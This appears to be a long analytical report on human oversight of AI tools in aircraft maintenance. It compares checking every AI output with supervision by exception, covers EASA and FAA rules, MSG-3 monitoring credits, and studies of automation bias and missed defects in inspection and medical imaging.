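Nothing in the release rules specifies how many AI outputs an inspector must open. EASA is now writing rules specific to AI.

EASA consulted the public on its first formal AI proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. The draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to comply. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reports that it also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

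EASA planned to publish its second proposal, on individual fields of aviation, in 2026, but its list of consultations from late July did not include it. The project covers maintenance. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list Regulation 1321/2014, which contains Part-145, among the rules to amend, and maintenance organisations among those affected.

#### Article 14 and human oversight

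The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14 on human oversight. Under that article, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on. This is weaker than requiring them to check each output. The article lets the extent of oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and its context of use. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people biometrically, such as by their faces.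 An airline could satisfy Article 14 with either a human-in-the-loop or a human-on-the-loop arrangement, so the article does not by itself support the case for validating every recommendation.

#### Whether Article 108 reaches the hangar

It is also doubtful whether these requirements apply to a borescope tool. The AI Act mostly leaves aviation to its own rules. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it makes certain rules under the EU's civil aviation regulation. The original list included rules made under Article 17 of that regulation, which is the basis for the Commission's aircraft maintenance rules.

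In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. The online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the law's recital describes the extension as a technical correction, and that aviation keeps its existing authorities and approval procedures.

Two features limit Article 108's effect on maintenance. It addresses the Commission, so an airline acquires no new duty until the Commission changes the aviation rules. It also covers only AI systems that are "safety components", which the 2024 Act defines as components of a product or AI system that perform a safety function for it, or whose failure endangers people or property. Software built into an aircraft's flight controls could clearly be one. Damage-detection software on a hangar laptop is not part of the aircraft in the ordinary sense,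 even though a missed crack could kill people. The more natural reading is that Article 108 does not cover such a tool, but the definition's reference to dangerous failures leaves room for argument.

EASA seems to be treating the matter separately. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list visual inspection and troubleshooting support as uses of AI in maintenance. They also show work on trustworthy AI tools as separate from the rulemaking project. EASA's later paper likewise leaves it to each field's rules to determine which tools need qualification.

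Vendors tend to present the rules as more settled than they are. *AI Trustworthiness in MRO Software*, a blog post by the maintenance-software company Ramco, places continuing airworthiness and decision support within the scope of EASA's framework. That matches EASA's plans, but the framework is still a draft. iFactory gives 2026 as the year when the obligations for high-risk AI begin. The Digital Omnibus has superseded that date, and the commentary on the law gives 2 August 2028 for machinery. A maintenance organisation should therefore ask a vendor which rule in force applies to its product and what evidence there is of the product's miss rate.

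#### The American position

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set out its approach to AI in its non-binding *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap advises against personifying AI and favours treating it as a tool for which people remain responsible. It also recommends introducing AI gradually, and distinguishes models whose behaviour is fixed before use from models that continue to learn in service. It does not prescribe how a mechanic should treat AI output before approving an aircraft for return to service.

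An older rule, section 43.13 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives mechanics more practical direction. It requires them to follow the manufacturer's current manual or other methods acceptable to the FAA, and to use any special test equipment the manufacturer recommends or an equivalent the FAA accepts. Mechanics can presumably consult AI as an additional aid while examining every blade as the manual prescribes, but if they let the software replace that examination, the FAA must accept the substitute. This is close to EASA's principle, although the American rule predates AI in maintenance.

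### Blame without control

Critics of mandatory human approval object that a signature can assign blame without giving the signer real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. Her cases included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

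The same could happen in a hangar. Suppose an airline allows 20 minutes to review 80 blades, or 15 seconds each. The software has been right for months, gives no reasons, and marks only a few blades. When the inspector spends longer on the unmarked ones, a manager asks why the aircraft is late. If a cracked blade later fails, the card will have the inspector's signature on it, but not that of the manager who set the time or the company that trained the model. Everyone involved can say that a qualified person validated the result.

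Defenders of validation can answer that a person signing off maintenance has more control than a pilot in an emergency. The pilots of Flight 447 had only minutes to understand their situation. An inspector can insert the borescope again, call a colleague or leave the card open while the aircraft stays on the ground. Part-145 obliges the organisation to provide enough people and to allow for fatigue, and under EASA's guidance the certifying engineer decides whether to check more. An airline that allows 15 seconds per blade has not provided the conditions that validation depends on. EASA recognises this danger in its 2026 paper and suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

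This answer depends on airlines providing those conditions, and commercial pressure makes it likely that some will not. An airline can at least check by recording how long inspectors spend on each image and how often they disagree with the software. If an inspector has confirmed 5,000 marks in a year without rejecting one, either the tool produces almost no false alerts or the inspector has stopped judging the marks.

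Supervision by exception does not remove the problem either, because the inspector still signs for all 80 blades after checking perhaps two. The airline or the vendor could relieve the inspector of blame for the rest only by accepting responsibility for what the software does unchecked, and would need the evidence of reliability that qualification requires. The objection is therefore a reason to give inspectors time and authority, or to move responsibility elsewhere, but it does not show that checking less is fairer to them.

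The objection is harder to answer when the tool makes predictions. An inspector who doubts a marked dent can measure it, but a planning engineer who doubts a forecast that a pump will fail within 50 flights has no comparable test. A pump that works today may still fail next week, and the model may have used more sensor readings than anyone could review. If the airline relies on such forecasts for safety, it needs evidence that the model is reliable, even if a person approves every recommendation.

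## The case for supervising by exception

Once an airline has good evidence that a tool is reliable, having an engineer approve every output may add little safety, and it takes time from other work. Supporters of supervision by exception would therefore accept routine results without an engineer's approval and send the engineer only the doubtful or serious ones.

### More data than people can read

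Suppose a drone takes 1,500 photographs of each airliner and an inspector spends 15 seconds on each photograph. Reviewing one aircraft's photographs then takes more than six hours. A base that handles ten aircraft a night would need about 62 hours of viewing, or eight inspectors who do nothing else for a whole shift. The numbers are invented, but any airline that photographs whole aircraft has a similar workload problem. It can hire more inspectors, if enough are available, or spend less time on each photograph. Otherwise, it has to let software dismiss most of them.

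Aircraft sensors now produce even more data, so much that evaluating it requires sophisticated machine learning, according to EASA. No planner could read every vibration measurement from a fleet, so a person who checks a prediction is always checking something that software has already selected.

Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, report that the vast majority of inspections reveal no defects, while maintenance accounts for up to 20 per cent of an airline's direct operating costs. Their review comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), with co-authors at Airbus and Delta Air Lines, which both stand to gain from replacing manual checks. An inspection that finds no defects still gives the airline grounds to keep flying the aircraft, but if a sensor can provide the same grounds, the inspector's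 time is better spent elsewhere.

Repetition may also make inspectors less careful. An inspector who has confirmed 2,000 sound panels in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may confirm it without really looking. Even careful inspectors miss some damage, so supporters judge the software against how inspectors actually perform rather than against perfect detection.

The best argument for supervising by exception is that it can direct inspectors' attention to where it does most good. Suppose an inspector has five hours for 1,000 images, 20 of which show damage. Viewing them all allows 18 seconds each, and the inspector finds 70 per cent of the damage, or 14 cases. If software instead selects the 100 most doubtful images, the inspector can spend three minutes on each and finds 95 per cent of the damage among them. That is about 17 cases if the selection includes 18 of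 the 20 damaged images, but only about 11, fewer than by viewing everything, if it includes 12.

With these invented detection rates, supervision by exception does better only if the software refers at least 15 of the 20 damaged images to the inspector. The argument therefore depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A model can report high confidence in a wrong answer when damage is unlike anything in its training data, and the inspector would never open those images.

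### Who would automate the release itself

Letting software accept a panel or schedule an inspection is a much smaller step than letting it certify that the aircraft may fly, and people who favour the smaller step do not necessarily want software to certify aircraft.

Meissner and colleagues come closest to the second view, since they want continuous monitoring to determine an aircraft's airworthiness status. But the last stage of their framework produces advice for qualified staff, who must be able to open the underlying data when the system reports an anomaly. EASA goes no further than software that schedules inspections for people to carry out. I know of no clear advocate of automating the signature, though there may well be one. The practical incentive is weak in any case, because a whole night's work needs only one release signature but involves thousands of images.

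### How MSG-3 decides what people inspect

Aircraft maintenance already has an accepted way to introduce supervision by exception, through MSG-3, the method that determines which inspections an aircraft needs. MSG-3 is named after the Maintenance Steering Group that began it.

According to Meissner and colleagues, analysts first identify how a system can fail and how each failure would affect the aircraft. They categorize each failure by whether the crew would notice it and whether it threatens safety or only costs money. They then choose a task and an interval. The task may be lubrication, a test that a hidden protective device still works, an inspection, or overhaul or replacement at a fixed age. If a failure is safe and affordable, they may leave the part alone until it breaks.

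An inspection counts as effective only if it reliably detects deterioration, there is a definite limit to compare the deterioration with, and enough time passes between the first detectable sign and the failure. The manufacturer's analysis leads to a Maintenance Review Board Report, from which each airline develops its own schedule. Many of the routine inspections on an airline's work orders come from that report.

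The condition about time can favour monitoring. Suppose a valve shows signs of deterioration only 50 flight hours before it fails. A check every 1,000 flight hours would fall within that period one time in twenty, so the analysts would reject it. A sensor that records the valve's behaviour on every flight could catch the problem in time. The monitoring need not be as good as a human inspection in this case, because no inspection is practicable.

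### Replacing a scheduled check with monitoring

IP 180, a proposal from April 2018 according to *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of PHM System for Aviation*, brought monitoring into MSG-3. It is an issue paper of the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), through which aviation authorities agree changes to MSG-3 with manufacturers and airlines. IP 180 adds a further level of analysis, in which analysts can replace a repetitive task with a process that uses data from the aircraft. They consider whether an alert would come early enough and whether the monitoring is effective.

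A mechanic might check a filter for blockage every 1,000 hours. Alternatively, a sensor can measure the pressure on both sides of the filter during each flight, and software can raise an alert when the difference passes a limit. This is supervision by exception, because nobody examines the filter unless there is an alert. Until then, the aircraft keeps flying on the software's implicit assessment that the filter is clean.

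This route has a narrow scope. IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) repeats that monitoring may replace only tasks unrelated to safety. It may not replace candidates for certification maintenance requirements, which are mandatory checks arising from the aircraft's certification. A participant in the board's 2022 meeting pointed out that the change affects only systems, not the analysis of structures or of whole zones of the aircraft. IP 180 is therefore a precedent for monitoring a filter by exception, but not for letting software dismiss a crack in the fuselage.

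Progress has been slow. The minutes in IMRBPB (2022) record that the authorities voted to include IP 180 in the next revision of MSG-3. At the meeting, Raffaele Iovinella of EASA suggested that the industry might one day stop calling maintenance "scheduled", because it would combine fixed intervals with predictions and monitoring.

By May 2025, seven years after the proposal, Boeing had approved Maintenance Review Board Reports that included health monitoring but considered it too early to assess how well the monitoring worked (IMRBPB, 2025). Airbus was still in a trial phase and expected its first applications by the end of the year. A revision of the method, MSG-3 2025.1, was also due that year, and EASA's *IMRBPB Annual Meeting 2026* lists further changes for agreement.

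### What evidence regulators require

A maintenance credit is the industry's term for a regulator's permission to drop, postpone or reduce a scheduled task because a monitoring system covers it. The most detailed guidance is for helicopters. The FAA expects an applicant to describe the use, understand the physics of the failure, define how to validate the system and plan a controlled introduction into service. Even for helicopters, credits have been hard to obtain. The policy board's 2023 minutes, published by EASA, record that the helicopter industry still knew of no monitoring system certified for credit.

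For airliners, the approval may involve two authorities. Under the 2021 amendment, the staff who certify the aircraft type also certify the monitoring equipment on board. The amendment does not specify who approves the equipment and software on the ground. Airbus and Boeing had both proposed that the airline's national authority approve them, and the board found their proposals adequate but too detailed to include. A machine-learning model would often run on the ground, so airlines in different countries could face different requirements for the same model.

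The standards body SAE International is also developing guidance that covers the whole aircraft. But its *ARP7122 Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* expressly does not answer "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?" It leaves the criticality level and the safeguards for the applicant and the regulator to decide.

The DLR review finds gaps of this kind throughout the guidance:

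| Guidance | What it provides | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA and EASA guidance for helicopters | Detailed steps for installing and validating a monitoring system | A route for potentially catastrophic failures, and an equivalent for airliners |
| FAA Advisory Circular 43-218 | A list of subjects to cover, including data transmission, ground equipment and staff qualifications | A way to show compliance, which the FAA leaves to the holder of the design approval |
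| IP 180 and its 2021 amendment | A place for monitoring within MSG-3 | A measure of effectiveness, and requirements for the hardware and software |
| SAE's ARP 5987 and ARP7122 | A ten-step process that includes a comparison with human inspectors | A method for determining how well the monitoring performs |

Even with better documents, it would be hard in practice to measure how often a monitor misses a fault, because this requires faults and nobody will plant real ones in a safety-critical system on an aircraft in service. Airlines also want to extend an interval without first waiting for the longer interval to pass. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation. They usually assume that a model that predicts the available test cases adequately will also be valid for related, untested cases.

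Meissner and colleagues propose 14 development objectives, from identifying the monitored system's failure modes to training the staff who will use the advice. One is to demonstrate sufficient performance in diagnosing faults and predicting failures. A regulator still has to decide what is sufficient, which is hard because real failures are scarce.

### Corrosion inspections timed by use

EASA's example of corrosion planning shows what supervision by exception could look like before a work order exists. Airlines now inspect an aircraft for corrosion at a set age and then at set intervals, which they occasionally adjust based on how severe the corrosion is. EASA imagines a system that would assess each aircraft separately, using data on where it had been, the temperature, rainfall, pollution and de-icing fluid it was exposed to there, and its cargo (EASA suggests that seafood might matter).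 The system would also learn from corrosion that inspectors had found on other aircraft.

An aircraft that had spent years on humid coasts might be inspected earlier, and one from a dry region later. Inspecting later saves money and reduces the risk of damage from gaining access to the structure.

The planning engineer could receive a regular report on the whole aircraft, perhaps weekly, or a warning only when an area reaches a set threshold. EASA sees advantages in both and suggests an airline could combine them. The choice affects oversight because an engineer who receives only warnings learns nothing about an area just below the threshold.

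EASA points out that people could always override the system by rejecting an inspection it requests or carrying out one it has not requested. In practice, the second is harder to do, because nothing prompts the engineer to question an inspection that the system has wrongly postponed.

Even if software did all the scheduling, a person would still eventually inspect the structure. An error by the model would delay the discovery of corrosion but would not cause a corroded part to be recorded as sound. The harm from the delay would depend on how fast the corrosion grew. An airline could limit that harm by giving each inspection a deadline that the model cannot extend.

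### What airlines use now

Few public examples show software scheduling aircraft maintenance by default. Boeing's approved reports are the clearest, because under IP 180 an alert can replace a scheduled check. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* reports that the airline is deploying the planning platform AISmartPlan, but deployment alone does not show whether the software's schedule takes effect without a planner's approval.

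Inspection from images is further from supervision by exception. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* reports that Delta may now inspect its Airbus and Boeing aircraft with drones, and that Jet Aviation in Switzerland may use them for general visual inspections and after lightning strikes. The article suggests that AI could help inspectors assess the pictures faster, but the inspectors would still make the assessment. Boeing and the drone company Proxim go further by combining drone inspection with automatic damage detection. According to *Autonomous Inspection*, they began with the C-17 military transport and now offer the technology to commercial customers. Detecting damage automatically is still different from accepting a panel that no human has looked at.

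Even the use of cameras is still disputed. MSG-3 defines a general visual inspection as one made from within touching distance, so looking at a drone picture does not qualify. Manufacturers and airlines have asked the policy board to allow visual aids, but in 2025 the board returned their proposal for the third consecutive year. A Canadian official said that nobody had yet assessed whether an inspection using such aids was equivalent to the traditional one, while the FAA's representative disagreed with the board's position. An Airbus participant said that mechanics commonly use mobile phones as video aids, and Iovinella replied that this did not comply with Part-145.

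A separate standard may settle part of the question. *Open Consultation for ED-359* (2026), from the European standards body EUROCAE, invites comments until 20 October 2026 on draft guidance for drone inspections, including their equivalence with physical ones. EUROCAE has left machine learning out of the first version because the participants did not consider it a priority, so the standard would give little help to an airline that wanted software to dismiss images no person had seen.

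### Damage that the software dismisses

Suppose the software detects a faint line beside a row of rivets, classifies it as a scratch in the paint and records the panel as sound. The line is a crack, but no one looks at the picture. The certifying engineer then signs that there are no known dangerous non-compliances. The statement is true even though the airline has a photograph of the crack on its server, because no one knew the crack was there.

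The main weakness of supervision by exception is that supervisors can overrule only the decisions that reach them, so they cannot intervene when the software wrongly screens out a crack. The wording of the release stays the same, but the engineer signs it knowing less about the aircraft.

Supporters can point out that inspectors also overlook cracks, and that the certifying engineer does not know about those either. But software errors can spread more widely, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake across the fleet. When one inspector overlooks a crack, another may catch it at the next check. The person who sets the model's alert threshold also decides in advance which signs of damage thousands of inspectors will not see.

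#### Validation before use

An airline can first run the software alongside ordinary inspections, with inspectors still examining everything, including panels the software dismisses. Any crack they find on a dismissed panel counts as a miss by the software. Meissner and colleagues mention controlled introduction as a way to build trust in monitoring systems.

Damage is rare, which weakens such a trial. If one panel in 500 is damaged, a trial of 5,000 panels will contain only about ten damaged ones, too few to establish a low miss rate.

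#### Sampling in service

After the trial, inspectors can keep examining a random selection of the panels that the software did not flag, preferably without knowing its result. These checks could reveal that the model has become less reliable, for example after a change of camera. The airline would need to keep the images for these checks, including any that a filter would normally delete.

Sampling measures how often the software goes wrong but does not protect each aircraft. If inspectors examine 5 per cent of dismissed panels, a cracked panel that the software has dismissed has a 95 per cent chance of escaping the sample. The airline might discover a problem with the model while that aircraft is already flying with the crack. It would then have to re-examine the stored images from the whole fleet, and perhaps recall aircraft for inspection.

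#### Redundancy

A second, different check can protect the individual aircraft. Many structural inspections recur, so a later one may find a crack that was missed the first time. But if the same software reads both sets of pictures, it may repeat its mistake unless the crack has grown visibly. An airline gains more protection by having a person make every second inspection or by using another method, such as ultrasound.

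Monitoring also needs a backup because the absence of an alert can mean either that a pump is healthy or that the data never arrived. Boeing's proposal for the 2021 amendment therefore made the airline responsible for collecting data by other means when transmission fails. The software also has to distinguish "no fault" from "no data", so that a broken link does not count as a good result.

Meissner and colleagues report that the airline association IATA wants any monitoring scheme to let airlines opt out, with conventional scheduled tasks as a possible fallback. Airlines could then still use human inspection if the monitoring failed or they lost confidence in it, as long as they still had people who knew how to inspect.

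## Do engineers catch the machine's errors when they check everything?

Checking every output protects an aircraft only if the engineer notices when an output is wrong. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give maintenance engineers the same imperfect tool under in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements and count the defects they missed. Researchers have measured how much damage inspectors find without AI and have asked maintainers what they think of AI. But nearly all the evidence on how people handle wrong advice comes from pilots, students and doctors.

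### What maintainers think of AI

For *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) surveyed 102 people online between June 2025 and February 2026. About a third were maintenance managers, and slightly more were technicians. Of the respondents, 37 per cent trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42 per cent were neutral and the rest did not trust it. While 29 per cent would let an AI agent decide without them, 89 per cent said that being able to override the AI and stay involved was very or extremely important.

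Miller and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of respondents were confident in AI's ability to make accurate and timely decisions, but most of these were only "somewhat" confident. About 21 per cent of all respondents were very or extremely confident.

These respondents would clearly rather validate AI than supervise it, but the survey didn't measure how well they would validate it, because nobody inspected anything. An engineer who expresses distrust of AI in a questionnaire may still accept a plausible mark from it during a night shift, after reviewing dozens of others.

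### Inspection tools tested without inspectors

Most trials of inspection software leave the inspector out. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022), a study from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, tested 50 employees of an engine maintenance company and a commercial prototype AI on the same 20 borescope images. Eighteen of the employees were full-time inspectors, and the rest had some inspection experience. The 50 employees averaged 63.8 per cent accuracy, against 47.4 per cent for the software. The software raised about half as many false alerts as the employees but missed every bent blade.

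The software's score is now out of date, and the test put the software at a disadvantage by giving it one still image of each blade instead of the video it would normally use. The human score is less likely to be out of date. But the employees never saw the software's marks, so the study cannot show whether the marks would have helped or misled them.

More recent work has the same gap. *A data-driven approach for automatic aircraft engine borescope inspection defect detection* (Schaller, Li and Jenkins, 2025) tested a model alone and found that it detected defects in real images poorly when trained only on artificial ones. Turbomachinery Magazine (2024) reports that a borescope model from GE and Waygate had 33.6 per cent higher recall, the share of real defects it finds, than an earlier version, but says only that users are "expected" to detect more.

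Aust and Donskoy, who work for the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, report better detection in use and a 75 per cent cut in direct labour in *Enhancing Aircraft Engine Part Inspection Using a Handheld 3D Scanner*. Their scanner measures the surface of a part and doesn't advise the inspector, so the result has little bearing on automation bias.

The closest experiment to hangar work is probably one from non-destructive testing, which uses methods such as ultrasound and eddy currents to find flaws. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied how trainees evaluated eddy-current data with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Some trainees agreed with the aid's errors, while others rejected its correct results. Licensed inspectors might do better, but the experiment suggests that automated advice can mislead people in this kind of work.

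### What inspectors miss without AI

The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives the most detailed picture of inspection without AI. Floyd Spencer of Sandia National Laboratories and his colleagues brought 12 experienced inspectors from four American airlines to a hangar in Albuquerque for two days each, to carry out ten tasks on a Boeing 737 and on test panels with cracks of known length.

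| What they inspected | Real defects | Found by one inspector | False alerts by one inspector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riveted test panels | 117 cracks | 22 to 77 | 2 to 40 |
| Tie-clips in the fuselage roof | 24 cracked clips among 98 | 12 to 21 | 1 to 12 |
| Other areas of the aircraft | 64 flaws, nearly all cracks | 10 to 34 | Not counted |

Even the best inspector found only about two-thirds of the cracks in the panels. The figures for other areas of the aircraft are, if anything, too favourable, since most of the flaws counted there were listed because at least one inspector found them. One inspector also skipped some of those areas for lack of time.

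On the panels, 11 of the inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a crack when it was 0.16 to 0.36 inches (4 to 9 millimetres) long, depending on the inspector. The twelfth needed a crack of 0.91 inches (23 millimetres). Yet he was among the best at finding cracks on the aircraft, and the researchers suspected that the cracks in the panels did not look as he expected. An airline can't assume that an inspector who does well on one task will do well on another.

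Spencer's team also used video to work out why inspectors missed cracks. They counted a miss as a search failure if the inspector moved on from a cracked rivet without pausing, and as a decision failure if the inspector stopped for a closer look and then accepted it. The inspectors stopped at only 44 to 69 per cent of the rivets with visible cracks. Once they stopped, most of them usually judged correctly.

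Many of these cracks were smaller than manufacturers and airlines count on finding when they set inspection intervals, so the figures do not mean that half of all dangerous cracks escape inspection. Shepherd, Johnson and colleagues (1991) explain in *Phase I Progress Report* that designers assume metal aircraft will have cracks and choose an interval that should reveal each one before it becomes dangerous. If an inspection finds a crack half the time, three inspections will all miss it one time in eight, provided the misses are independent. They often won't be, because a crack in an awkward corner is hard to see at each inspection.

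The DLR review by Meissner and colleagues cites detection rates from other studies. For dents, they range from about 70 per cent for small ones on dirty, poorly lit surfaces to 96 per cent for larger ones on clean, bright surfaces. For visual anomalies in general, the range is 70 to 98 per cent. The review also cites Spencer for a 90 per cent detection rate at damage sizes "as little as 0.91''", but that was the result for the weakest of the 12 inspectors. The median was about 0.26 inches. An airline that repeated this mistake and took 0.91 inches as the human standard could approve software no better than the weakest inspector.

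#### Why search takes time

Meissner and colleagues also give the chance of finding a defect in a visual search of length t as 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time needed to find it. T increases with the area to be searched and decreases with the area the eye can take in at a glance. If a nick in a blade takes ten seconds to find on average, an inspector who searches for 15 seconds has a 78 per cent chance of finding it, while one who stops after five has a 39 per cent chance. But Colin Drury, who studied industrial inspection, found that false alerts increase steadily as inspectors keep looking.

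The formula describes one person's search better than it explains differences between people. In the FAA experiment, inspectors who spent longer on the riveted panels were not noticeably better at finding cracks.

A correct AI mark leaves inspectors almost no area to search, but they still decide whether the marked spot is damaged. Spencer's inspectors missed most of the cracks while searching, and most of them made that decision well. This is a strong reason to expect inspectors to find more damage with a good detector than without one.

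It is less certain that engineers would still search the rest of the surface. One frame in the Boeing 737 in Spencer's study had broken in two, and all 12 inspectors reported it, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches away. At least one inspector had deliberately stopped looking because the whole frame would need repair anyway, but the large break may have drawn the others' attention away from the crack. An AI mark could likewise cause engineers to miss defects beside it.

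### Following bad advice and missing unmarked damage

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person follows wrong advice, such as when an inspector rejects a sound blade because the borescope software marked a harmless deposit as a crack. They call it an error of omission when the software leaves a cracked blade unmarked and the inspector passes it.

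In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always accurate and in plain view, but the aid sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action.

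When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

The students in the laboratory had no licence to lose and were dividing their attention between several tasks, but professional training evidently does not remove the effect. In a related experiment that the same researchers published in 1998, airline pilots also missed about 55 per cent of the events that the automation failed to announce.

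#### Consent in the cockpit

The most direct test of human-in-the-loop as a procedure is Olson and Sarter's *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent instructions, and the automation proposed how to carry them out for the pilot's approval. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation proposed an inappropriate way to carry it out.

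The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and approved the proposal, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation was about to do more than they expected. They had checked that the proposal included what they wanted, but not whether it included anything else.

The same mistake could happen in maintenance software. An engineer might accept the entry "dent within limits" with a click that also records the panel's repeat inspection as complete. The engineer has checked the dent but doesn't know about the second entry. Time pressure is less severe in a hangar than during a descent, which should help, but only if the engineer thinks to look for a second entry.

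#### Radiologists and false readings

Inspecting borescope frames is more like reading medical images than like flying. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggested grades were wrong.

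| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the share of correct grades when the suggestion was wrong. Still, the most experienced group correctly graded fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The task was unusually likely to produce this bias, because neighbouring grades on the scale have no sharp boundary between them and a wrong grade did not always mean a missed cancer.

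Newer experiments find the same kind of error, though how often it occurs varies widely. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7 per cent of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon an initially correct estimate, although advice improved their performance overall. The rate may have been so much lower than in the mammography study partly because the experts made their own estimates before seeing the advice and could compare the two.

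Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI and who diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85 per cent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had learned that such models make mistakes.

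General warnings may help somewhat. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. But Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces remains limited. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that lay users were particularly likely to over-rely on AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly. An inspector judging a borderline nick after six months with the same tool would meet both conditions.

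#### How far this carries over to inspection

Errors of commission should be less common in a hangar than in the mammography study, at least for damage that an engineer can measure. An engineer can measure a doubtful dent, whereas a radiologist who doubts a grade has only the image and their own judgement. Handling the part also helps. In the Canterbury study, staff assessed removed engine blades with 76 per cent accuracy from photographs and 84 per cent when they could hold and feel the blade. These checks offer less protection inside an assembled engine, where the inspector sees only what the camera shows.

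Measurement does not catch errors of omission, because nobody measures a place that looks sound. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied such errors in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004). Professional film readers examined mammograms with a tool that marked suspicious areas, and a comparison group read the same films without it. When the tool left a cancer unmarked, readers using it made the right decision about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent for readers without it.

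The tool was primitive by current standards, and the researchers deliberately chose films on which it failed. A modern detector would leave far fewer cancers unmarked. But users have more reason to trust an unmarked image from a better tool, so an aircraft inspector may be less likely to catch a defect it misses.

### Why rare damage is easy to miss

Inspectors also seldom find anything, which makes their task harder. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping everyday objects, a task similar to screening luggage by X-ray. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

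People who rarely find a target learn to stop looking sooner, and may also want stronger evidence before reporting one. In some of the misses, people may have seen the target but given the wrong answer by mistake. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated a simple version of the task but let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. However, Wolfe and colleagues found that it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves.

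Professionals seem susceptible too, although the evidence is mixed. In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues varied the share of chest images showing disease from 2 to 28 per cent and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But radiologists who know they are being tested may search carefully however rare disease is.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a breast screening clinic, where fewer than one case in a hundred was positive. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a set in which half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. In another 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport security screeners also missed more when targets were rare.

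Inspection probably resembles the clinic more than the laboratory, since most routine inspections find nothing. Spencer's inspectors knew they were taking part in an experiment and found damage on nearly every task, so his benchmark results may be better than the same inspectors would achieve on an ordinary night.

AI makes the problem worse for anyone who checks everything. Suppose 20 panels in 10,000 are damaged, or one in 500. A detector marks 100 panels, including 18 of the damaged ones. Nearly one in five marked panels is damaged, so the inspector has good reason to examine each of them closely. The other 9,900 panels include only two damaged ones, or about one in 5,000. An inspector who must also review those is looking for damage that is about ten times rarer than it was across all 10,000 panels.

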